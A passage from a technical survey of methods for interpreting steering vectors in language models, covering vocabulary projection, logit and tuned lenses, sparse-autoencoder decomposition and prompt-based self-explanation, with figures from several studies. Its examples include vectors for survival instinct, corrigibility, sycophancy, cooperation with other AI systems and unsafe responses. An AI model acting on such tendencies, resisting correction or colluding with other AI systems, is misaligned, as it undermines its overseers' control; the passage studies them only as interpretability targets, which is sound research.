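Nadaf ran the largest test of vocabulary projection on steering vectors, applying it to function vectors for 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks include giving antonyms, past tenses, plurals, capital cities and Spanish translations. Each vector is the average activation at the last token of prompts with five worked examples, minus the average on the same prompts without examples. Each task had eight prompt wordings, and Nadaf reports accuracy at the best layer and strength.

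Many of these vectors work very well. The plural vectors, for instance, reached an average accuracy of 0.998 in the base version of Gemma-2-9B and 1.000 in the instruction-tuned version. Nadaf took the 50 highest-scoring tokens of each vector and counted how many matched any correct output of the task. The average share ranged from 0.003 to 0.035, depending on the model. The lowest share amounts to about one match in every seven lists. Even for tasks where steering accuracy exceeded 0.90, the lists contained fragments such as "deo", "aber", "aday" and "oman".

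The share of correct outputs is a strict measure, so a low value is partly to be expected. A vector that turns any English word into its Spanish equivalent can at most favor Spanish words in general, and only a few dozen of those are answers in the test set. If an antonym vector's top tokens were "opposite", "reverse" and "contrary", anyone could label it correctly, but the share of correct outputs would still be zero. The case against projection here therefore rests more on the fragments than on the percentages. Nadaf describes the lists as incoherent throughout but quotes only a few tokens and doesn't report having anyone try to label the vectors from the lists.

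The one partial exception, the task of giving a word's first letter, supports this reading. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, about 82 percent of this vector's top tokens were single characters, although not the correct letters for particular words, so "answers with a single letter" would be a useful label. Yet the vector's average accuracy in that model was only 0.357, compared with 0.892 for the past-tense vector, whose top tokens were unreadable. Evidently, the readability of the token list does not indicate how strong a vector is. Nadaf warns that someone who relied on the projection would wrongly conclude that a working vector was broken.

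An earlier paper, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, decoded the vectors for six tasks and tried to rebuild working vectors from the decoded tokens. The tokens were, in a phrase that Nadaf quotes, "not enough on their own to construct a working function vector". This problem is separate from incoherence, because a readable list can still leave out what makes the vector work. Cutting the list short causes most of the loss. A vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has coordinates, so the exact scores of all tokens would usually determine the vector's direction, but a person reading the top 50 tokens sees almost none of that information.

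Nadaf concludes that function vectors carry instructions for a computation rather than answers. In the small example above, v is this kind of vector. It contributes nothing directly to "hot" or "cold", and the later layer produces the right answer by combining it with the prompt.

### Reading the activations instead of the vector

The same study separately tests whether the logit lens can already recover the correct answer from the unsteered activations. The 10 out of 72 cases mentioned earlier, in which steering worked although the lens failed, come from this test. They concern what the model was about to do without the vector, so they do not show what the vector's own projection looks like.

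In the most striking case, the capitals task in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached an accuracy of 0.880, while the correct answer was among the lens's top ten tokens for at most 5.6 percent of prompts. The gap is smaller on average, since 0.880 is for the best of the eight prompt wordings and the mean is 0.665. The lens's low score is also unsurprising, because the lens did best at the last layer, where it shows the model's own next-token prediction, and the unsteered model answered only 8 percent of these questions correctly.

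The third detail is that steering is scored more leniently than the lens. Nadaf counts steering as successful if the correct answer appears anywhere in the next few generated tokens (five for most tasks), while the lens succeeds only if it gives the answer's first token immediately. A model that writes "the city of Paris" would pass the steering test but could fail the lens test. In the first-letter task, where the limit is three tokens, a reply that only repeated the input word would contain the right letter and pass the steering test.

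The count of 10 is also uncertain, because a later check found 14 combinations in the same category. At least part of the difference arises because the larger count includes the tuned version of Gemma on the task of reversing a sentence's sentiment, and the smaller count does not. The study's full results also contradict its claim that steering is always at least as accurate as the lens. For example, on translation into Spanish in the base version of Mistral-7B, the lens reached an accuracy of 1.000 and steering reached 0.92.

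The later check uses the tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. It learns a correction for each layer and applies it before the unembedding, because middle layers may store information in a different arrangement from the one the unembedding matrix decodes. Nadaf uses a restricted version that only rescales and shifts each coordinate separately. With this correction, 13 of the 14 answers remained unreadable. For the projections of the vectors, the average share of correct outputs rose only from 0.018 to 0.023.

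Restricting the correction to rescaling weakens this result. If a middle layer stores information in its first coordinate and the unembedding matrix reads it from the second, rescaling cannot move it there, but the full tuned lens could. Failure with a restricted correction is therefore weaker evidence than failure with a flexible one, not stronger as Nadaf argues, because a weaker decoder has more ways to miss information that is present. Even the full tuned lens would fail for a vector like v in the small example, because it applies one fixed correction and v has to lead to "cold" on one prompt and "hot" on the other.

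More powerful decoders found some of the missing answers. A small neural network that Nadaf trained on the activations recovered the answer in five of the original ten cases. A case counted as recovered only if the network beat an identical one trained on shuffled answers. When the task was to name an object's color, the network had the right color in its top ten for 82 to 88 percent of objects, but the one trained on shuffled answers did at least as well in every model, because the task has only about eight possible colors.

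### A projection score that does predict steering

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It also applies the logit lens to unsteered activations and records, at each layer, the share of prompts for which the correct token ranks first. Across 24 families of prompts, the highest share at any layer predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. For prompts about continents, the share peaked at about 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target token by 77 percentage points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For prompts about whether something is odd or even, the share stayed below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than one percentage point.

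The two studies use different kinds of vectors. Billa picks one answer, such as a particular country, and subtracts the average activation on prompts with other answers from the average on prompts with that answer. The resulting vector succeeds if it makes the chosen token more probable on the other prompts. The direct path can push toward the same token on every prompt, as this requires, but it cannot on its own produce a different token for each input, as a function vector must.

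The experiments also differ in the depth at which steering worked. In Billa's experiments on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the score was zero up to layer 15 for all five of the broader families tested. Steering worked only at late layers, where few layers remain to change what the vector contributes. In Nadaf's experiments on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer for the capitals task was between 6 and 7 on average, about a fifth of the way through the model. Billa explains the correlation by approximating the output after steering as the projection of h plus the projection of v. This treats the rest of the model as only the final readout, which is reasonable at layer 22 of 26 but poor at layer 6 of 32.

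Billa also infers a general rule from the results, that difference-of-means steering fails where the lens cannot decode the answer. The function vectors show that this rule does not hold for all steering vectors, even if some of the ten cases count only because the scoring was lenient. The rule also depends on carefully matched prompts. The 24 families have two possible answers each, similar numbers of items and consistent wording. Across a more varied set of families, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

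Billa briefly reports a result that is more relevant to labelling. When the vector itself was projected, the target token's score correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84 in three models. This is good evidence that projection captures part of the effect of single-token vectors, but the experimenter already knows which token to look up. Someone labelling an unknown vector has to find that token among the roughly 256,000 in Gemma's vocabulary. If the target ranked 500th for vectors that work and 50,000th for those that do not, the correlation would be high, but a list of the top 50 tokens would never contain the target.

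The score taken on activations is even less like a label. Scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted the steering effect in the 8-billion-parameter Llama almost as well as Llama's own scores, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The Qwen model has no access to Llama's vectors, but its scores can show that some concepts are easier to steer than others. This helps someone decide whether to make a vector, but not find out what an existing vector does.

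### Including the later layers

Researchers can include the effect of the later layers by adding the vector first and then applying the logit lens to the activations that follow. Nadaf did this, and the results varied by model family. In tuned Mistral-7B, the share of color questions with the correct answer among the top ten tokens rose from 0.012 to 0.918. In base Llama-3.1-8B, the share for the capitals task never exceeded 0.078 at any layer, although steering worked. Nadaf suggests that Mistral's vectors write the answer into the residual stream, while those of Llama and Gemma redirect attention or other processing. But if the readings include the last layer, where the lens matches the model's next-token prediction, Llama's low figure probably also means that the steered model tends to write something else before naming the capital. This method produces an answer for each prompt, so someone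 still has to work out what the answers have in common.

The Jacobian lens gives a single list for all prompts. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, write it as the ordinary logit lens with one extra step before the final normalization, which multiplies the activation by the average effect of a change at that layer on the final activations at the same and later positions. For a steering vector, this would restore the term D(h)v, averaged over many texts. But the average can mislead, as in the "merci" example. In the "hot" and "cold" example, adding v raises the score of "cold" by 2 on one prompt and lowers it by 2 on the other, so the average is zero and the top token is again "deo".

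Both lenses also work poorly for concepts that take more than one token to name. When Llama-3.1-8B processes a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the Jacobian lens ranks the token "black" eighth, but that token could begin "black coffee" as well as "black hole". Gong and colleagues extend the method by first giving the model the original prompt and a high-ranking token, which it completes into candidate phrases. They then insert each candidate into a fixed text containing an instruction to remember the concept, followed by an unrelated fact about Paris. They subtract the usual activation values from the activations over that fact to get a vector for the phrase, and compare its effect with that of the activation they want to read.

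The method was tested on 2,400 questions that require the model to use an unnamed intermediate concept to reach its answer. On average over five models, the right phrase ranked in the top ten for 36.6 percent of questions when the Jacobian lens supplied the first tokens, and for 54.5 percent when a related method called the R-lens supplied them. An existing method that relies on a predefined list of concepts reached 21.7 percent. Most failures occurred in the first stage. When the right phrase was added to the candidates by hand, it ranked in the top ten for 80 to 99 percent of questions, depending on the model and the lens.

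All of these readings are of activations from real prompts. A steering vector would be harder to read this way because it comes without a prompt, and the first stage relies on the prompt as well as the token. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the phrase correctly in 89.9 percent of cases, but "black" alone could begin either "black holes" or "black coffee".

The second stage looks more promising for steering vectors because its candidates could come from any source, including a person's guesses. It compares vectors by their average effect on the final activation, so directions that don't affect the later layers' output drop out of the comparison. The two equivalent vectors that nearest-direction naming called "French" and "numerals" would therefore receive the same ranking of candidates, as long as the directions without effect are the same on every prompt.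 The phrase vectors can also change the model's answers. When Gong and colleagues replaced one concept's vector with another's inside the model, its answers shifted toward those that fit the new concept.

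## Decomposing the vector into sparse-autoencoder features

Vocabulary projection can only describe a vector with tokens, and no single token means "give the opposite of whatever word comes next". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns another set of reference directions from the model's own activations. Researchers have already labelled many of these directions, so a steering vector could be described by writing it as a sum of them and reading the labels. However, passing the vector directly through the SAE gives nearly the same list as passing in a vector of zeros. Several fixes exist, but most need more than the vector itself.

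### How an SAE turns an activation into labels

An SAE has an encoder, which converts an activation a into a much longer list of numbers f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is the coefficient of one feature. To compute it, the encoder multiplies the activation by that feature's row of W_enc and adds the feature's bias, a fixed number from b_enc. The function σ then replaces negative results with zero, and in some SAEs small positive ones too. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of W_dec, by its coefficient and adds up the results.

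*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives the usual training objective. Since the coefficients are never negative, it amounts to minimizing

‖a − â‖² + β Σ fᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second makes every active feature costly, so most coefficients end up at zero.

Researchers label the features later, usually by inspecting the texts on which a feature's coefficient is large or by running an automated procedure that does this (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *VASAE*). The resulting label describes when the feature is active. Zhang and colleagues propose instead to name each feature after the token with the nearest embedding, and they train the SAE so that its features lie close to token embeddings. Like the labels "French" and "numerals", these names describe a feature's position rather than its effect.

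To describe a steering vector v, a researcher puts it into the encoder in place of the activation a, takes the features with the largest coefficients, and summarizes their labels in a phrase. The phrase will predict what v does only if the coefficients are right and each label describes the effect of adding its feature. This direct method gets the coefficients wrong. The labels also often fail to describe the effects, because some features mainly reflect the input and others mainly affect the output, a distinction that *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) draws.

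### The same features for a vector of zeros

Mayne and colleagues decomposed a corrigibility vector from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They computed the vector from 290 pairs of prompts and tested it on another 50. One prompt is a question about whether the model consents to becoming less helpful to users who do not pay. They used layer 14, where the vector steered best. Their SAE came from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained mostly on the base version of the model. It has 16,384 features, about 173 of which are active on an average token.

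They also gave the encoder a vector of zeros. Adding zeros to an activation changes nothing, so a correct decomposition would contain no features.

| Rank | Corrigibility vector | Vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | feature 4888: 95.04 | feature 4888: 89.06 |
| 2 | feature 15603: 36.34 | feature 15603: 35.94 |
| 3 | feature 12695: 22.64 | feature 7589: 19.80 |
| 4 | feature 7589: 18.89 | feature 15471: 11.84 |
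| 5 | feature 2350: 11.35 | feature 2350: 10.74 |

When a is zero, the encoder equation reduces to f = σ(b_enc), so the values in the right-hand column come only from the SAE's biases. The left-hand column is similar because the steering vector is far shorter than the activations on which the SAE was trained, so its dot products with the encoder's rows are small compared with the largest biases. A summary of the labels of features 4888 and 15603 would therefore describe the SAE, not the steering vector.

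Six other vectors, for behaviors such as sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, gave similar results. Features 4888 and 15603 came first and second every time. The sycophancy and survival-instinct vectors had the same top five features as the zero vector, in the same order, so a reader would have to give both vectors the same label.

The table contains some information about the corrigibility vector. Feature 12695 is missing from the zero vector's top five, so its coefficient there is at most 10.74. The corrigibility vector therefore raised it by at least 11.90, but raised feature 4888 by only 5.98. Subtracting the zero vector's coefficients would put 12695 ahead of 4888. This correction is crude, because a feature with a bias far below zero would stay at zero for both vectors, however relevant it was.

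### Why lengthening the vector does not help

Mayne and colleagues found that scaling up a short steering vector to the length of an ordinary activation does not work, because the vector also lacks something that ordinary activations contain.

Activations have components that hardly depend on the text. On random prompts, for example, the dot product of the activation with the encoder row for feature 4888 is strongly negative on average. The SAE has learned a bias of 86.20 to offset this, which brings the total close to zero. (By the encoder equation, the zero vector's coefficient should equal this bias, but the paper gives 89.06 and does not explain the difference.) A difference-of-means vector lacks these components because they appear in both averages and cancel in the subtraction. Without them, the bias is no longer offset and gives the feature a large coefficient.

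Scaling up the vector cannot restore what the subtraction removed. The corrigibility vector adds 5.98 to the coefficient of feature 4888, so a vector ten times as long would add 59.8 and raise the coefficient to about 149, further from its usual value near zero. The hallucination vector lowers the same coefficient by 7.33, so making it about 12 times as long would cancel the bias, but only by coincidence, and other features would need different multipliers. An enormous multiplier would make all the biases negligible, but it would also activate every feature whose encoder row has a positive dot product with v, which could be thousands of features.

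### Negative coefficients

When one activation is subtracted from another, the result can have negative as well as positive feature coefficients. Suppose the activation on consenting answers is 3 times "agreement" plus 2 times "software", and the activation on refusing answers is 4 times "objection" plus 2 times "software". The steering vector is then 3 times "agreement" minus 4 times "objection". Since σ never returns a negative number, the SAE can at best represent the "agreement" part, although the "objection" part is larger.

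Mayne and colleagues encoded the activations from both sides of the corrigibility pairs. Of the features that were active on either side, 51.2 percent were stronger on the negative prompts, and the direct method gives such features a coefficient of 0.00. A share near one half is unsurprising, because swapping the two sides would turn 51.2 percent into about 48.8. This figure counts tiny differences as much as large ones, but the pattern holds for large differences too. Among the 100 features that differed most between the two sides, the number that were stronger on the negative prompts ranged from 44 for survival instinct to 58 for corrigibility, so the direct method leaves out about half of the main components of every vector they tested.

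The SAE can also replace a negative coefficient on one feature with a misleading positive coefficient on another. Feature 14004 was strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones, so the vector should contain a negative amount of it. The SAE instead gave a positive coefficient to feature 3517, which was rarely active on either set. The two features point in roughly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.82. Suppose both directions have length 1 and the vector is −10 times feature 14004. Its dot product with feature 3517 is then +8.2, which pushes the encoder to activate feature 3517. A reader would conclude that the vector adds the concept of feature 3517, when it removes the concept of feature 14004. Feature 3517 also fits the vector poorly, since even its best multiple would leave a remainder of length 5.7 out of 10.

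The label "adds feature 3517" could still be correct for some prompts. When feature 14004 is active, adding the vector weakens it, but when 14004 is inactive, adding the vector may push the activation toward feature 3517. Mayne and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it for future research. Their experiments show that the direct method gets the coefficients wrong. They do not test whether any list of features predicts the steered text, so they do not establish how accurate a label based on correct coefficients would be.

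### Encoding the texts before subtracting

Their own proposal is to change the order of the two steps. The SAE first encodes the ordinary activations, as it was trained to do, and the subtraction comes afterwards:

v = W_dec (mean f on positive texts − mean f on negative texts) + difference in mean reconstruction errors

The decoder bias cancels, and the encoder biases have already been applied during encoding. A coefficient can now have either sign, so feature 14004 would get a negative one and feature 3517 would get one near zero. But the SAE makes errors on both sides of the subtraction, and the last term contains them.

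Conmy and Nanda (2024), in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, had already tried this in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. They subtracted the activations on "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those on "I talk about weddings constantly", which gives one steering vector for each token position. The strongest features, after cancellation between the two sentences, were:

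| Feature active on | Size |
|---|---|
| spaces | 64 |
| "wedding(s)" | 63.1 |
| "talk" | 56 |
| "about" | 43 |
| "wedding(s)", a second feature | 37 |
| "constantly" | 31 |

Most of these labels correctly describe the words of the source sentence, but they do not show which parts of the vector make the model write about weddings. The feature for spaces comes first only because the researchers padded the shorter sentence with spaces. The original vector steered better after they removed two such features from it.

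They judged each version by how often the model's continuations contained wedding words and how much the vector damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text. A vector rebuilt from the two encodings was clearly worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones. A vector made only from hand-picked interpretable features of the positive sentence was much worse. In a related test, they started with the ten strongest features of the positive sentence. Including three to five features active only on the subtracted sentence, with negative coefficients, improved the vector drastically. These features seemed to concern the word "constantly", and the researchers could not explain why subtracting them mattered so much. In this case, at least, the negative coefficients affect steering in a way that nobody would have expected from the feature labels.

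A vector for anger, computed as the activation on "Anger" minus the activation on "Calm", gave a simpler result. The strongest feature on the last token of "Anger" was labeled anger and accounted for 16 percent of the summed coefficients on that token. Adding this feature alone steered better than the full vector, but it worked best when added at just over 30 times its size in the decomposition. The experiment therefore shows that the anger feature is a good steering vector, but it is weaker evidence that the feature explains how the original vector works.

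Later work has used the same comparison of encodings to improve steering vectors. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, rank features by how much their average coefficients differ between positive and negative texts. They keep the top k features, set the rest to zero, rebuild the activations and compute the difference of means from the result. Their success rate is the increase in the share of answers that show the target behavior, measured on 50 questions per behavior. In Llama-3.1-8B, keeping 1,000 of 131,072 features raised the success rate for cooperation with other AI systems from 38 to 46 percent. For refusal, the best success rate with this method was 32 percent, compared with 34 percent without it.

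The larger of these changes is only four answers out of 50, and it comes from the best of four values of k, so chance could account for much of it. More importantly for labelling, a description made of 1,000 features is too long to read. In Gemma-2-2B, Zhao and colleagues kept as few as ten features, but they added the SAE's reconstruction error back to every rebuilt activation. The vector therefore still contained everything the SAE could not express, and the labels of the ten features may not account for its effect.

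Encoding before subtracting also requires the contrasting texts used to make the vector. An auditor may not have them, and a vector trained by gradient descent may have been made without any. Even with the texts, the resulting list of features describes how the model's activations differ between them, not what adding the vector does.

### Finding coefficients for a finished vector

When only the vector is available, a researcher can use the SAE's dictionary of directions without its encoder. In another part of the DeepMind update, Lewis Smith describes how to find coefficients by searching the dictionary. The simplest search, matching pursuit, picks the direction that has the largest dot product with the vector, subtracts that direction scaled by the dot product, and repeats this on the remainder until it has the desired number of features.

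Suppose the dictionary contains "formal" = (1, 0) and "French" = (0.6, 0.8), and the vector is 2 times "formal" plus 5 times "French", or (5, 4). Its dot products are 5 with "formal" and 6.2 with "French". Matching pursuit picks "French" with a coefficient of 6.2, which is too high because the two directions overlap. The remainder is (1.28, −0.96), so the next step picks "formal" with a coefficient of 1.28, which is too low. Gradient pursuit, the version that Smith uses, readjusts all the chosen coefficients at each step, which moves them toward 5 for "French" and 2 for "formal".

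This repair removes the encoder bias because the search does not use the encoder, but it does not solve the problem of negative coefficients. Classical versions of the search allow them, but Smith's version sets them to zero to match SAEs. If the vector were −5 times "French", neither product would be positive and the search would return nothing. If the dictionary also contained a direction nearly opposite to "French", the search would pick that one, just as feature 3517 stood in for feature 14004. Allowing negative coefficients would raise the question of which of the two directions to choose, and Mayne and colleagues consider this the more fundamental difficulty.

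The search method also affects the list of features. Smith compared the coefficients that gradient pursuit and the encoder gave for ordinary activations. For one arbitrarily chosen feature, the two methods agreed well when the feature was strongly present, but their low coefficients were barely correlated. The lower entries in a decomposition may therefore depend as much on the algorithm as on the vector.

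In *Extracting SAE task features for ICL*, a 2024 post, Kharlapenko and colleagues tested both approaches on function vectors in Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. They made these vectors, which they call task vectors, by averaging the activations between the input and output of worked examples. Because nothing is subtracted, the vectors should still contain the constant components that difference-of-means vectors lose. But passing them through the SAE still damaged them, and the vector for translation into Spanish lost almost all of its effect. Gradient pursuit also failed without modification. In some cases, the first 30 or so features it picked were active on most tokens and had little to do with the task.

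Some of the features further down were informative. For the antonym vector, they included features active on "I run around the city, but I never move", on a sentence about 50 successful and 50 unsuccessful employees, and on code that defines a list of likes followed by a list of hates. A reader could plausibly infer "opposites" from these examples, but would struggle to do so from fragments like "deo" and "aber". Such features were hard to find among the roughly 100 active ones.

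The researchers therefore refined the decomposition with gradient descent, starting from the encoder's coefficients and adjusting them so that the model gave more probability to the right answers on prompts without examples. A penalty on the size of the coefficients removed features that did not help. This left 8 to 15 features, many of which the researchers judged to be related to the task. A few features that are active on most tokens also remained, and removing them made the vector significantly worse.

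The refined vectors often worked better than the originals. On translation of whole sentences from English to Spanish, for example, the original single-word translation vector had a loss of 18.1 and the refined one had a loss of 14.7 (lower is better). This is a drawback for describing the originals, because the surviving features describe a refined vector that behaves differently. The researchers rate the method's faithfulness to the original vector as low. The method also needs prompts with known answers, so the user must already know what the vector does.

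The follow-up paper, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025), reports more positive results. It finds that a sparse sum of SAE features approximates task vectors well, and that some of those features make the model perform the task without examples when added on their own. This is good evidence that the dictionary contains useful directions for such vectors, as long as a method other than the encoder selects them.

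### Training a new SAE on differences

The repairs so far all use dictionaries trained on ordinary activations, and researchers disagree about how useful these are for steering. In a later post in *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, Google DeepMind reports negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and gives research on them a lower priority. *AXBENCH* also found that SAE features steered worse than simple baselines. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this comparison understates how well SAEs steer. Even if SAE features steer poorly, a dictionary of them could still help to describe a vector made in another way.

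*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026) avoids the mismatch between steering vectors and ordinary activations by training an SAE on differences between activations. The method, Steering Vector Dissection, starts with a positive and a negative set of texts. One experiment contrasts biomedical questions and answers with general instructions, and another contrasts unsafe responses with safe ones. For each token's activation in the positive set, the researchers find the most similar activation in a batch from the negative set and subtract it. This gives many small steering vectors, which an SAE with only 16 features, about four of them active at a time, learns to reconstruct.

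The training data, like a difference-of-means vector, lacks the constant components, so the SAE doesn't need large biases to offset them, and its decoder has no bias. Coefficients still cannot be negative, but the SAE can learn a direction that points away from a concept, which would be hard to learn from ordinary activations alone. When Hiramatsu and colleagues lengthened the difference-of-means vectors to match the training data and passed them through the SAE, the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals. This result is reassuring, but the test was not hard, because a difference of means is close to the average of the SAE's training data. The reconstructions also used 9 to 14 of the 16 features, so a complete description of one of these vectors would have to mention most of the dictionary.

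To label each of the 16 directions, a language model compared steered with unsteered answers to ten instructions. For the biomedical vector at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, four labels survived all later checks:

- "Cell-signaling and gene-regulation terminology"
- "Medical treatment and procedure jargon"
- "Frames the topic in terms of research studies and findings"
- "Clinical discussion of diseases and medical complications"

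A vector made by contrasting unsafe responses with safe ones also contained components labelled as refusal, although its name suggests the opposite.

Hiramatsu and colleagues then steered the model with each direction on 128 new instructions. A second language model scored every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it matched the label. They kept a direction only if its label was relevant to the positive texts, its average score was above 1.0, and a panel of language models considered it distinct from the others. Across two models, two layers and two sets of texts, 36 of 128 directions met all three criteria.

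The share of labels that were right could differ from 28 percent, because a direction could fail if its label was irrelevant or duplicated another, and the researchers scored only the labels they had already found relevant. The 36 labels may not have high label accuracy either, since the threshold is half of the maximum score and the paper does not give individual scores. Some directions have labels that fit new steered answers reasonably well, so Hiramatsu and colleagues are right to call their results an "existence proof", but the share of labels that would fit without selection is unknown.

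The scoring also includes no unrelated label for comparison. A judge that reads an answer full of medical terms might give a high score to both "medical disease terminology" and "clinical treatment terminology". Language models write the labels, score them and select the final set, and the paper reports neither human ratings nor how often the judges agreed.

### Whether the parts are easier to describe than the whole

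The second experiment measures how consistent each vector's effect is. For each of 128 further instructions, a language model names the main concept that steering introduced into the answer. The researchers convert these names into text embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs. A high value means the vector has much the same effect on every prompt, so one short label could fit. The table compares the undivided difference-of-means vector with its surviving components. The last column gives the results when the researchers skipped the SAE and applied the same selection to 16 randomly chosen differences. The numbers in brackets show how many directions survived.

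| Texts and model | Undivided vector | SAE components | Random differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical, Qwen layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.209 (3) |
| Biomedical, Qwen layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.187 (2) |
| Biomedical, Llama layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.249 (1) |
| Biomedical, Llama layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.389 (2) |
| Unsafe, Qwen layer 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 (7) | 0.549 (2) |
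| Unsafe, Qwen layer 20 | 0.241 | 0.423 (5) | 0.230 (1) |
| Unsafe, Llama layer 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 (6) | 0.276 (2) |
| Unsafe, Llama layer 23 | 0.155 | 0.291 (4) | none (0) |

The components are more consistent than the undivided vector in seven of the eight rows. In the remaining row, the undivided vector scored 0.504 and the components scored 0.438. That undivided vector already had a narrow effect, since it mostly produced text about cyberattacks. When Hiramatsu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different random seed, the components scored higher in that row too, 0.574 to 0.505.

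Selection explains part of the advantage, because a direction passes only if its label fits most answers, which requires a fairly consistent effect. Even the random differences that passed were more consistent than the undivided vector in five of the seven rows that had any. But only 13 random differences passed, compared with 36 SAE directions, and the SAE directions were more consistent than the random differences in six of those seven rows.

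The concepts behind the averages show what the undivided vector does. With the biomedical vector at layer 20 of Qwen, the most frequent concept, "mouse model", came up only four times in 128 answers. Most of the others appeared once, including "immune signaling", "black hole candidate events" and "heavy traffic fuel consumption increase". For the treatment component, "medical prophylaxis" came up 13 times, and many of the other concepts were drugs or procedures. One was "use of spaghetti in medical procedures", which suggests that the vector adds medical language to whatever the user asked about. A few answers were gibberish, which is not surprising because the vector added for labelling was 0.8 to 1.0 times as long as an average activation.

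The consistency of a vector's effects is separate from the accuracy of its label. The label could be wrong even if the vector had the same effect on every prompt. If the effects varied, a broader label, such as "adds scientific and medical terms of many kinds", could still be correct and help a reader predict something about most answers.

The parts also depend on how the researchers divide the vector. They replaced the SAE with singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the data as possible. These directions were about as consistent as the SAE's, but their labels differed. For the biomedical texts at layer 15 of Llama, the SAE gave two components, for cell signaling and disease. Singular value decomposition gave five, including "Discussion of climate change" and "Emphasis on mental health and well-being".

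The number of surviving components also depends on the size of the SAE. For the unsafe vector at layer 13 of Qwen, it rose from 7 with 16 features to 18 with 64 and 33 with 128, and the labels became more specific. Hiramatsu and colleagues found that the components were most consistent when the SAE had 128 features, but they used 16 in their main experiments because that was enough to support their claims and each additional candidate increased the cost of running the language-model judges.

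## Placing the vector in a prompt that asks for its meaning

A language model can write about almost anything, so its descriptions are not limited to the directions in a dictionary. Researchers have therefore taken a prompt such as "The meaning of X is", replaced the activation of X with the vector, and let the model finish the sentence. This method requires no training, dictionary or contrasting texts. Its weakness is that the vector also steers the model describing it. If the model writes "ocean", it may be describing the vector, or the vector may have pushed it into writing about the ocean.

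### From a vector to a sentence

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out the general procedure:

1. Run a model on an ordinary text and record the activation at one token and one layer. (Someone who already has a steering vector skips this step.)
2. If necessary, transform the activation, for example with a learned linear map when a different model will do the explaining.
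3. Run the explaining model on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X", as far as a chosen layer.
4. Replace the placeholder's activation at that layer with the recorded one, and let the model continue from there.

When Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied this to the last token of "Alexander the Great", activations from early layers produced descriptions of Great Britain, those from later layers produced descriptions of the Great Depression, and only those from still later layers produced descriptions of Alexander. Vocabulary projection is a special case in which the replacement happens at the last layer, so only the readout remains. Replacing at an earlier layer lets the model write a whole description, but they warn that the later computation may add information that the activation never contained.

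Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method and a way to spot such additions. In their standard prompt for LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, the user's message is just a placeholder repeated five times, and the reply begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They replace all five placeholders at layer 3 and repeat the replacement for every word the model writes. Each word t then gets a relevancy score:

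score(t) = P(t | prompt, earlier words, vector) − P(t | prompt, earlier words)

Suppose the description is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". "Everest" might have a probability of 0.6 with the vector and almost zero without it, so it scores about 0.6. "Attraction" might have a probability of 0.70 with the vector and 0.65 without it, because the model is likely to predict it after "popular tourist" anyway, so it scores only 0.05.

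Chen and colleagues tested the method on short stories from a text-based game, where the model had to choose which of two states an object was in. It chose correctly in 60 to 80 percent of cases, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Guessing would give about 50 percent. The activations came from real text, as they did in most of the Patchscopes work. Steering vectors are harder to interpret this way because they differ from ordinary activations, which is also why SAE encoders give wrong results for them.

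### Choosing the layer, the scale and the question

SAE features are closer to steering vectors because they are also directions with no natural length. *Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues, 2024) asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X" and began the model's answer with 'The meaning of the word "X" is "'. At layer 2, it replaced the activation of X with the feature's direction multiplied by a chosen scale. Making the replacement at layer 0 or at the input embedding also worked.

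The features came from later layers, mainly 6 and 12. Inserting them at layer 2 assumes that a direction means much the same throughout the model, an assumption Chen and colleagues also make. This is risky for a steering vector, because a vector made for layer 13 but inserted into the explanation prompt at layer 2 passes through 11 layers that never process it during steering.

The scale mattered most. At low scales the model gave varied, contradictory explanations. At high scales it gave generic ones, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". Every layer normalizes its input, so it processes long and short vectors in the same way. Scale still matters because the layer then adds its own update to the vector. These updates probably outweigh a short vector within a few layers but barely change a very long one.

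Adding the vector to the placeholder's activation, instead of replacing the activation with the vector, keeps the shared components that a difference-of-means vector lacks, but the placeholder's own meaning can then enter the description.

To avoid reading explanations at every scale, Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for a score that would pick a good one. They tried two measurements:

- **Self-similarity** is the cosine similarity between the feature and the activation at layer 16 on the last token of the prompt. It indicates whether the feature's direction has reached the place where the model starts its answer. It keeps rising after the explanations have turned generic.
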